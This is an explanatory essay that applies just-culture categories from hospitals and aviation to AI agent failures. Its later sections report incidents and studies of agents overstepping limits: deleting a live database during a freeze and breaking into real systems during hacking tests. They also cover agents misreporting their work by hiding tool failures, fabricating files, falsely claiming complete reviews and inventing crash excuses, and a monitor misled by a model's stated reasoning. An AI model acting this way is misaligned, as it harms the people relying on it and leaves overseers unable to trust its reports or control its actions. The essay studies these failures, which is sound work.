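Reports triple in all three versions of the second year, and only the radar count distinguishes them. Hospitals can get a similar count by reviewing patients' charts. The US health department's inspector general did this and found that hospitals had missed half the harm in its sample.

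This method probably overstates how candid people are about errors that only they know about. Controllers know that radar is recording them, so they have less reason to conceal an error that shows up on it. They might, for example, report 60% of those errors and 5% of the ones that leave no trace. An independent measure such as radar can still show whether candour is rising.

Few organisations publish even this much. The Belgian air traffic provider skeyes says in *Safety culture* that it receives 20 times as many reports of safety events as it did 15 years ago, and calls this a clear sign of its safety culture. It sensibly recommends dividing reports by the number of flights. This corrects for increased traffic, but it doesn't distinguish greater willingness to report from more frequent errors.

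Christensen's Danish figures show that a change in the number of reports can mean different things in different years. In autumn 2002, Denmark ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which a plane enters a runway when it should not. Reported incursions involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The rise looks like better reporting, since the campaign presumably did not make pilots more likely to cause incursions. The later fall looks like better safety, as Christensen thought, and total reports to the regulator held up over the period. However, private pilots could still have lost interest in reporting once the campaign was over.

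An increase in reports can also reflect more accusations. A study of more than 500 safety reports at VCU Health in Virginia classed a quarter of them as punitive, according to PSQH's *Avoid Punitive Approach to Your Safety Event Reporting*. A nurse who files a report to get a colleague into trouble raises the total without admitting an error of her own.

### The better-led units with more errors

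In the best-known study of this problem, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) wrongly expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

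Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across units, and staff in units with more detected errors tended to rate their nurse manager more highly. The correlation between detected errors and how well the manager coached staff was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Differences in how ill patients were did not explain this correlation, which became slightly stronger after adjusting for them.

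Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. A nurse in a punitive unit said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. The manager of the most open unit called a non-punitive environment essential.

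A note separates errors by how the investigators found them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports. Its correlation with errors that chart review also found was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if good managers affected how many errors people reported more than how many they made.

With only eight units, though, these numbers are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. When staff rated directly whether their unit held mistakes against them, the more forgiving units did have more detected errors, but the correlation was 0.44 and not significant either. Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her explanation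 for the correlation is unusually good, but the study does not establish that replacing a punitive manager would increase a hospital's error reports.

### What hospital surveys add

Surveys avoid the problem of small numbers but have other problems. Half of the 600,000 staff surveyed at more than 1,100 US hospitals thought that their mistakes were held against them, according to a retired surgeon's column in Physician's Weekly (2018). The proportion was much the same several years later.

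Researchers have also used such surveys to link fear with reporting. *Baseline assessment of patient safety culture in public hospitals in Kuwait* found that staff rated their hospitals lowest on responding to errors without punishment, and reported that its statistical analysis confirmed that fear reduces reporting. In *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)*, feedback stood out. Each additional point staff gave their hospital for telling them about errors was associated with a 0.43-point higher rating of how often people reported events.

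These are correlations between two answers from the same person. A nurse who likes her hospital may say both that she has little fear of punishment and that she reports errors often, even if neither affects the other. The surveys also usually ask how often people generally report errors rather than counting actual reports.

One comparison of countries is some evidence against the idea that fear of punishment discourages reports. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* found that staff thought their department relatively forgiving of error, yet two thirds of them had not reported any incidents in the past six months. Among the countries compared, staff in the United States saw their workplaces as the most punitive but reported most often. Countries differ in too many ways for this to refute the idea, but it does suggest that removing fear is not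 enough and that people also need a reason to report.

*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work with infectious agents, which help explain why some errors go unreported. Twelve said that their organisation had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. One interviewee described a colleague who retrieved HIV samples without safety goggles. The vials burst and some of the liquid got into the colleague's eyes, but the colleague hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding.

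In those interviews, people repeatedly mentioned blame, stigma and fear of losing their jobs, but also complicated paperwork and the belief that every report leads to more rules. A supervisor who encouraged reports said the team took two or three years to stop seeing them as negative. Vijayan recruited the interviewees from her own network, so their accounts are anecdotal and don't establish how common such fears are, but they are evidence that a person can hide an error even at serious risk to their own health. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains, who generally liked just culture, and concluded that it had not yet achieved its potential for reporting.

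### Does adopting just culture change anything?

By the late 2010s, most American hospitals said they had a just culture, so researchers could compare them with hospitals that did not. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety*, combined a survey of 270 hospitals, 211 of which had adopted just culture, with public quality ratings and the results of the national staff survey.

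Edwards found no more links between just culture and public measures of safety than chance would produce. Staff did not regard hospitals' response to error as appreciably less punitive, and only 45% of their answers on that subject were favourable. Managers' ratings were about 20% higher. Only 25 hospitals listed self-reports among their three main sources of cases for peer review, and hospitals with a just culture were no more likely to do so. Physician's Weekly quotes Edwards as advising hospital leaders to be "cautious about the Just Culture model".

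That is a fair warning to a hospital about to spend money on a training package. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because Edwards could compare only hospitals that said they had adopted just culture with those that said they had not. A hospital can display Marx's three categories and still suspend nurses for slips, and the staff survey suggests that many did something like this. In the 33 hospitals whose informant thought just culture had made a strongly positive difference, peer review was rated somewhat better. But the same informants probably supplied both opinions, and those who were enthusiastic about just culture may have rated peer review generously too.

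Public quality ratings are also a poor test of whether staff are open about errors. If just culture led staff to reveal more errors, a rating based on recorded harm could get worse while patients became safer. The finding about self-reports counts more heavily against just culture, because an increase in self-reports is the main benefit claimed for it.

Newer work on the same staff surveys doesn't settle the question. ECRI and The Just Culture Company, which David Marx founded, analysed two decades of results and measured how punitive 12 industries are, according to The ICE Community. They urge hospital leaders to address punitive cultures. In ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed*, Marx calls it "foundational" to encourage employees to report actions they did not intend. He may well be right, but comparing industries cannot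 show what happens to reporting when one of them becomes more or less punitive. The Just Culture Company also promotes just culture, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

In a better study, researchers would randomly choose some of a hospital group's wards to adopt just culture a year before the others. They would check that managers in the early wards had stopped punishing slips, and would use chart review to measure what share of errors staff reported.

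### Mersey Care's restorative approach

Mersey Care, an English mental health trust, went further than most hospitals when it adopted Sidney Dekker's restorative approach in 2016. In *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), Kaur, de Boer and colleagues found that suspensions and dismissals fell after the change, while staff reported more adverse events and more of them felt encouraged to seek support.

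The evaluation estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million a year, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs. Salary costs fell by £4 million, and the trust saved about £1 million on legal and termination expenses. The researchers attributed half of the total to the restorative approach. They considered that share conservative, but it was a judgement, and a sceptic could as reasonably have chosen a tenth.

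Dekker co-wrote the evaluation with the trust's chief executive and its head of workforce. They had better access to the records than an outsider would, but they also had reason to hope for a good result. The evaluation had no comparison trust. The fall in suspensions is hard to count as a result of the policy, because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people as part of it. The increase in reports is more interesting, and Denmark also saw an increase, but without an independent count of errors the trust's increase is a before-and-after correlation at one organisation.

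### Pilots who avoid doctors

American pilots generally need a medical certificate as well as a pilot certificate, and they can lose the medical certificate if they develop certain illnesses. This is clearly a protective restriction, and people don't regard it as a punishment. A pilot with epilepsy has done nothing wrong, and the FAA grounds the pilot only because a seizure in the cockpit could kill people.

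Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots online for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*. Fifty-six per cent said they had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. Almost 46% had sought medical advice informally, and 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire.

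Those percentages may be too high for pilots in general, because pilots with a grievance about medical certification had more reason to answer an online survey. They could also be too low, because someone who has lied on an official form might not admit it even anonymously. The survey asked pilots directly why they hid information, so it is better evidence of their motives than a correlation between two scores would be, though it is not an experiment.

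The FAA treats falsification severely, so concealing an illness can itself lead to punishment. Some of these pilots therefore risked a sanction to avoid a restriction that carried no blame. In the inequality, the loss from reporting is months or years of flying, while a pilot with mild depression may be right to think that nobody will ever find out.

This seems to contradict Denmark's experience, where controllers reported more even though a report could still lead to retraining or loss of certification. The difference is probably that a controller who reports one lapse can expect to keep working, while a pilot who discloses a disqualifying illness can expect to stop. People respond to how much they could lose and how likely they are to lose it, much more than to whether the regulator calls it protection or punishment.

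To encourage pilots to be honest about their health, a regulator can make restrictions shorter, narrower or more predictable where safety allows, but it can't let an unfit pilot fly. An employer can also keep paying a grounded pilot, which removes much of the reason to hide an illness without putting passengers at risk.

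## Can an AI agent's failure be classed as error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness?

An investigator can ask a nurse what she thought a scanner's warning meant, and her answer strongly affects whether the hospital coaches or disciplines her. An AI agent will also answer fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what caused its action. Unlike a hospital investigating a nurse, researchers can put an agent back in nearly the same situation as often as they like and change one detail to see whether it acts differently.

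### What evidence would point to each class?

Suppose a shop's agent sends refunds to the wrong accounts. Different records would suggest different classes.

| Evidence | Error | At-risk behaviour | Reckless behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The agent found the right account, then entered the number from the next row | The agent skipped the name check on this refund and on 200 earlier ones | The agent paid an account that the payment system had just flagged |
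| Stated reasoning | No mention of any risk | The check is slow and the names always match | The money may go to a stranger, but the queue has to be empty by noon |
| Warnings it received | None | A general notice at the start of the task | A specific warning immediately before the payment |
| Instructions it had | Clear, and the agent followed them | Check every name, but also clear the queue by noon | Stop if an account is flagged |

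The log is the most reliable of these. It can prove that the agent's input included a warning, but not that the warning influenced what the agent did next. The instructions establish which rules applied. As with a nurse, breaking a rule doesn't by itself amount to recklessness.

The remaining evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It bears most directly on awareness, but it is also the easiest evidence to misread, because a model can act on something it never writes down or write a justification for a step it would have taken anyway.

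Repeating the same task helps to identify a slip. If the agent enters the wrong number once in 50 identical attempts, "slip" is a fair description. If it does so 45 times, something about the agent or the task is causing the mistake, and the shop should expect it to recur.

### Can a model be aware of a risk?

Reckless behaviour requires awareness of the risk, which is hard to establish for a model even with a complete log. A warning may sit in the middle of hundreds of pages of input, where the model could have overlooked it. The model may also give different answers depending on who seems to be asking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes asking the company's model Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers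 described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. We would assume that a person who did this had one belief and was more candid about it in private, but it isn't obvious that the model had one belief.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in its outputs or actions, without assuming that it thinks as people do. Two investigators can therefore agree on a classification without first agreeing on what a mind is. But recklessness loses part of its meaning when it is defined only by behaviour. An agent that failed to connect a warning with its next step may produce the same logs as one that weighed the warning and carried on, and just culture treats those two cases very differently in people.

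The opposing view is that there is more to find out, because a model's internal state can carry information that its text omits. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions to examine 234 actions during which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

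An investigator can make progress without resolving this by checking whether the warning was in the agent's input, whether the agent identifies the danger when asked at that moment, and whether it stops when someone states the danger more plainly. An agent that stops has behaved like a person who hadn't appreciated the risk, while carrying on looks more like recklessness. The answers are enough to decide what to fix, though perhaps not whether the agent deserves blame.

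### The causes of a deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr, during a code freeze. SaaStr's founder had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three categories, borrowing from how aviation investigators trace a crash to causes within the organisation. The categories apply to the Replit case as follows.

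| Category | What it covers | The Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, and the software connecting the model to its tools | The freeze was an instruction, and the software did not enforce it. Nobody outside Replit can tell what the model's training contributed |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The agent had credentials for live data, its development work reportedly shared a database with the live site, and its task seemed to need a change that the freeze forbade |
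| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | The agent may have missed that the database was live, misjudged what its command would do, or put the task ahead of the freeze |

The last row contains the just culture question. Not noticing that the database was live would be an error. Running a command while wrongly believing it was harmless would be at-risk behaviour, and knowingly sacrificing the data to finish the task would be reckless. Public accounts don't establish which of these happened. Ezell and colleagues would want the agent's full inputs, reasoning and actions, the exact model version, and the state of the database before and after to find out. Public incident databases contain almost none of this because they rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports.

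The agent's confession that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze" is weak evidence of recklessness, because the agent wrote it after the deletion. It is evidence that the agent could describe the freeze by then, but little evidence of what role the freeze played when it ran the command. The evidence for the first two rows of the table is stronger, and those rows are enough to justify separating the databases and taking away the credentials.

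Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify failures by what the people involved could see, stop or undo. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases and derived 12 kinds of failure, grouped by whether the trouble arose during a task, in the response to an error, or over a long period of use. They coded only what the reports described and did not infer intentions. They class the Replit deletion as "insufficient control", because the founder had no way to enforce the freeze. Another coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, which they class as "no timely intervention".

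All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when a person was involved at every step and when the agent worked largely alone. Of the 60 failures that nobody had time to stop, 54 occurred when the agent worked largely alone. The counts reflect what journalists and volunteers write about, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it lacks roughly 230 incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

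This taxonomy can't separate a slip from recklessness, and isn't meant to. The founder would have had just as little control whichever it was.

### Running the substitution test as an experiment

Researchers can apply Reason's substitution test (would a comparable person probably have done the same?) to an agent by putting a different model in the same situation, or by keeping the model and changing one part of the situation.

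Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did both on a large scale, using the ROGUE-AI system. They began with 253 reports of agent incidents and built 108 offline replications of 96 of them. Nearly every replication had at least one matched control, designed to differ only in lacking the hazard reported as the cause. In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests erase and rebuild a table in the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Ordinary code then checks whether the records have survived, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

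Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions. In the Replit case, they erased the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard, while the records survived in all 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the original agent was blameless, because running a test is less blameworthy than some of the commands that agent might have run.

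ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, but this headline result is generous because one harmful session was enough to count. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in only 57 of the 108 replications. When the researchers then worked on the other 51, older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 without any changes to the replication. Another 16 reproduced it after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

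Twelve incidents never reproduced. Seven of them involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. In three, which came from tests of whether models stay inside their test environments, nothing in the task gave the agent a reason to take the harmful step. The last two were attacks using planted instructions, which the model recognised and refused. A failed replication therefore doesn't show that a report was false. The result also depends on how someone rebuilds the incident. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only six cases.

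The five models had mostly the same results on the substitution test. All of them caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. If an agent failed in one of those 18 situations, replacing it with a rival model would probably not have helped.

If five models all make the same mistake, that excuses an agent less than the same mistake by five nurses would excuse a nurse. Reason's test assumes that the comparable person is competent, but models trained in similar ways may share the same weakness. A failure shared by every model is ordinary, but it also gives an operator more reason to keep all of them away from live data.

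The researchers then took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose again five times, with and without a single change. Some of the results resemble the classes used in just culture.

| Finding | Sessions | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely repeated the harmful step | 14 | Error |
| A warning about the hazard, placed either early or late, at least halved the harm | 53 | Error or at-risk behaviour |
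| Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm | 63 | At-risk behaviour, or a badly set task |
| The model kept taking the step despite every change, including a warning just before it | 42 | Possibly reckless behaviour |

(A session can count in both the second and third rows, and some sessions fit none of the four.)

Wang, Alam and colleagues describe the 42 sessions in the last row as ones where the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. DeepSeek's model accounted for 22 of them and Google's for 15. "Saw" may be too strong, given a separate set of 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of those, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard, but its text never named it as a hazard before it acted. In 15 sessions the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. That looks more like inattention than like a nurse who reads a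 warning and ignores it to go home on time.

In situations where the models nearly always caused harm, a note naming both the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate of harm to 1 session in 40 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 62% or less for the others. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the rate at 83% or higher. Repeating the rule the agent was breaking did little. So most of these agents behaved at least partly like people who hadn't understood what could go wrong, which is the usual reason for coaching.

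The study excludes agents' own accounts as evidence of cause. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's model omitted or denied the harm, and one of OpenAI's models did the same in 18 of 49. Even an accurate account would not prove much, because a model can give a plausible reason for an action that was not the actual cause. The researchers counted a factor as a cause only if changing it reduced the harm.

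### Anthropic's contested case

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during four tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had given them fictional companies to attack and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner gave them access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers the three incidents then known and calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On that account, the models made an honest mistake because they believed what they had been told. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying it should not have judged what Claude believed solely from what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness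 and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. This definition is broader than the one in just culture, which requires awareness of the danger. The three models that Anthropic studied in detail fit the narrower definition to different degrees.

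**Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time.

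The strongest evidence of recklessness comes from replays at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With added signs that the system was real, it wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. However, it abandoned the plan every time the replay flatly stated that the system was on the public internet, and Anthropic found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading. A person who argues away a danger because they want to finish a job is somewhere between at-risk and reckless, and Mythos 5 seems to be too.

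Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic paused replays of the incident to question the model, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had authorisation in 75%. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator cut that share to zero. This closely fits at-risk behaviour, since the model wrongly treated a risky act as justified and stopped when told otherwise. It had also barely considered whether it was authorised, and when asked who exactly had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

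An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed copy, and broke into an outside system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Judging the model by the original run would have mistaken good luck for good judgement, which is a form of outcome bias.

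Anthropic also ran its own version of the substitution test, by giving other Claude models the same history just before a harmful action.

| Original model | How often it held back in the replay | How often other Claude models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | Mostly 53% to 67%, and 80% to 100% for four of them |
| Research model | Near 0% | From near 0% to about 85% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | Mostly 20% to 49%, and about 82% for the best |

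Mythos 5 clearly fails the test. The other two are harder to single out, because several models in the same position did little better. These comparisons cover only one next step, and each model had to continue from another model's earlier actions. Anthropic made all the models, so it was judging its own products. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Decoder, METR has said investigators of such incidents need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

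The case also shows that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Dividing responsibility between operator and model

The people running these tests made several ordinary mistakes. They told the models something false, set no limits on where to search, and did not check whether the machines could reach the internet. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried seven more times, and meanwhile broke into someone else's system. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way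 to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes from the shared supplier that this was one problem in the supply of tests, not four separate failures by models. The supply problem did let the models out, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models given the same history. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

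The developer's choices also matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on safety tests, but within the normal range of variation, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls this a mistake. Unlike the model's own conduct, this decision fits the categories of just culture easily. It was at-risk behaviour, because people underestimated a risk that they took for a reason that seemed good at the time.

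Each party has an incentive to emphasise the part others played. An operator can call an agent reckless to avoid explaining why it had the password to a live database. A developer can point to the operator's settings. Investigators can partly check both claims by replaying the incident. If removing the hazard prevents the harm whichever model is running, the operator could have prevented it. If a different model avoids the harm in the same setting, the developer probably could have prevented it too. Both were true of Mythos 5, so a finding against one party does not clear the other.

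## Do AI agents, and the people who run them, hide errors?

Investigators can replay an agent's failure only if somebody tells them it happened. The agent often has the evidence first, because a tool's error message goes into its input before any person reads it. The operator may find out next, but it benefits from the agent's work and may not want customers to know how often the agent fails. The developer that trained the model can learn of failures at many operators, and has to answer for them to regulators and customers. Researchers have far more evidence about whether agents hide errors than about whether companies do, because they can break an agent's tools on purpose and check what it reports.

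### Broken tools and confident answers

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models with 200 tasks that the agents could not properly complete. For example, a user might attach a document and ask about it after the researchers had disabled every tool that could open it. The honest response was to report the problem.

| The problem | What counted as concealment | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
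|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | Answering without mentioning this | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning this | 55% | 90% |
| The agent cannot open the file, but can open a similar one beside it | Using the other file and keeping quiet about it | 2.5% | 90% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading a file | Not reporting the failed download | 30% | 97.5% |
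| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 0% | 82.5% |

Some agents that could not download a file wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. In 70% of tasks where the file did not exist, one DeepSeek model did this without disclosing it. GPT-5 also created files but labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically against deception, which may explain its 0% in the last row. It still failed to report an unreadable file 62.5% of the time.

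"Deceivers" is a strong word for what the study measured. It counts any agent whose final report makes the work look more successful than it was, even if the agent overlooked an error message rather than hid it. Some agents do seem to have noticed the problem. One log recorded "Dose found: None" before the agent gave a specific dose of a blood thinner. GPT-5 also judged the answers, including its own, though most of the judgements were simple, such as whether an answer mentioned the failure.

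Agents can conceal errors without being threatened, as these did. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that an agent can easily treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch because it is just another line of text. A small experiment in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) supports the second suggestion. The researchers denied two Qwen models access to a data service. When a software layer changed how errors reached the models, they reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without that layer, they reported it in 7 of 12 runs and invented a result in the other five.

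### Newer models and real work

Agents also misreport work they could have completed but did not. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. Nothing was broken, and every set was small enough for the model to read at once. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

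These false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Simpler sets of files had not reliably produced false claims, so the researchers made the reviews larger and more demanding. The rates therefore do not apply to agents' work in general.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary work between software developers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted, and in 22.6% of them it misreported its own work. That share grew over time, though the overall rate of episodes fell. Because the study counted an episode only if the developer objected, it leaves out every false report that nobody caught and, like hospital records,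 is least informative about the best-hidden errors.

More capable models are not clearly more candid. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure. The two came from different developers, so the contrast may reflect their training more than their ability. Smyth and colleagues compared models within the Claude and GPT families and found that the more capable ones were about as likely as the others to mislead users about an incomplete review.

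### Asking in the right way

Agents often admit problems when asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. All 55 runs that cheated admitted it in a final report, but the 52 of those runs that used Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 had not volunteered it.

The form of the request also affects how often agents hide failures. Many of Guo's tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to write "I could not open the file". When the researchers removed that requirement, one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and the rates for two other models fell by 22.5 and 35 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also cut concealment, from 64% to 25% in the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% in Kimi K2 and from 78% to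 30% in GLM-4.5. The researchers call these reductions "limited" in their abstract, which seems harsh, though an operator could hardly rely on an agent that still conceals a quarter of its failures.

A format that has a place to report failure can also help. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool that had already failed and asked them to reply to the user.

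| Instruction to the model | Replies that falsely claimed success | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and do not claim unobserved results | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

This improvement is easy to make, but the tool had failed in every task. A model that always reported failure would have looked perfectly honest, so the test cannot show whether the form also makes agents deny successes. The wording and the layout also changed together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

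### Fabricated excuses under conflicting rules

Some agents invent a reason for not helping. When a team at the bank J.P. Morgan was testing a customer service agent based on GPT-4o, a tester wrote that the connection to the model would "die" unless the agent provided some information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a software crash, although no crash had happened. The agent went back to normal when the tester offered to verify their identity.

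Controlled tests in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) suggest that the agent feigned a crash for some reason other than fear of being shut down. The researchers told a GPT-4o agent to help customers with billing but blocked its access to the billing screen. They then added pressure in stages, each of which left the agent with the same number of honest options or fewer.

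| Stage | What the researchers added | Turns with a fabricated excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A warning of decommissioning, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints towards inventing one | 0 of 360 |
| Middle | No billing data to reveal, and no stepping out of the role of bank agent | 14 of 240 |
| Late | No appeal to bank policy and no retracting earlier claims | 71 of 240 |

In the early stages the agent said it was only an AI, suggested another department or revealed data it should have kept private. Once those options were gone, it began to describe a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems that appeared nowhere in its instructions. The agent fabricated information in six of the eight long sessions at the middle and late stages.

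The threat of decommissioning did not produce fabricated excuses while the agent had honest alternatives. The later stages apparently kept the threat in place, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect once those alternatives were gone. The tests used only one model, which is now old, and the late-stage instructions gave it sample excuses and fragments of error messages to build on. The count of fabrications is also debatable, because at an intermediate stage the agent blamed "audit restrictions" that its instructions never mentioned, yet the researchers recorded no fabrication there.

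AI agents sometimes mislead others even when they can refuse to explain themselves. In *Trilemma* (2026), 100 agents could explain their preferred task only by misleading someone or revealing a confidential reason, but they could also refuse to explain. When the researchers added an explicit request for honesty, the number of agents that made false claims fell from 30 to 28, while the number that misdirected the other party rose from 34 to 38.

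Operators write many of the rules that create these conflicts. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably tell an agent to stay in character, protect customers' data and never send anyone elsewhere. If the billing system then goes down, the agent may have no permitted way to tell the truth. The operator did not ask for a lie, but it can prevent one by letting the agent say that it cannot help.

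### Would the threat of demotion make agents hide more?

A person deciding whether to report an error weighs the consequences of reporting it against the chance and consequences of being found out. To learn whether an agent's behaviour follows the same pattern, researchers would have to vary what happens to it after an honest report. Several similar experiments vary something else.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models dilemmas and varied how much a person would lose by being honest. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and telling the truth will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and tended to favour it less as the potential loss grew. Reasoning before answering made them more honest. However, the losses fell on an imaginary employee,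 and the models had no errors of their own to admit.

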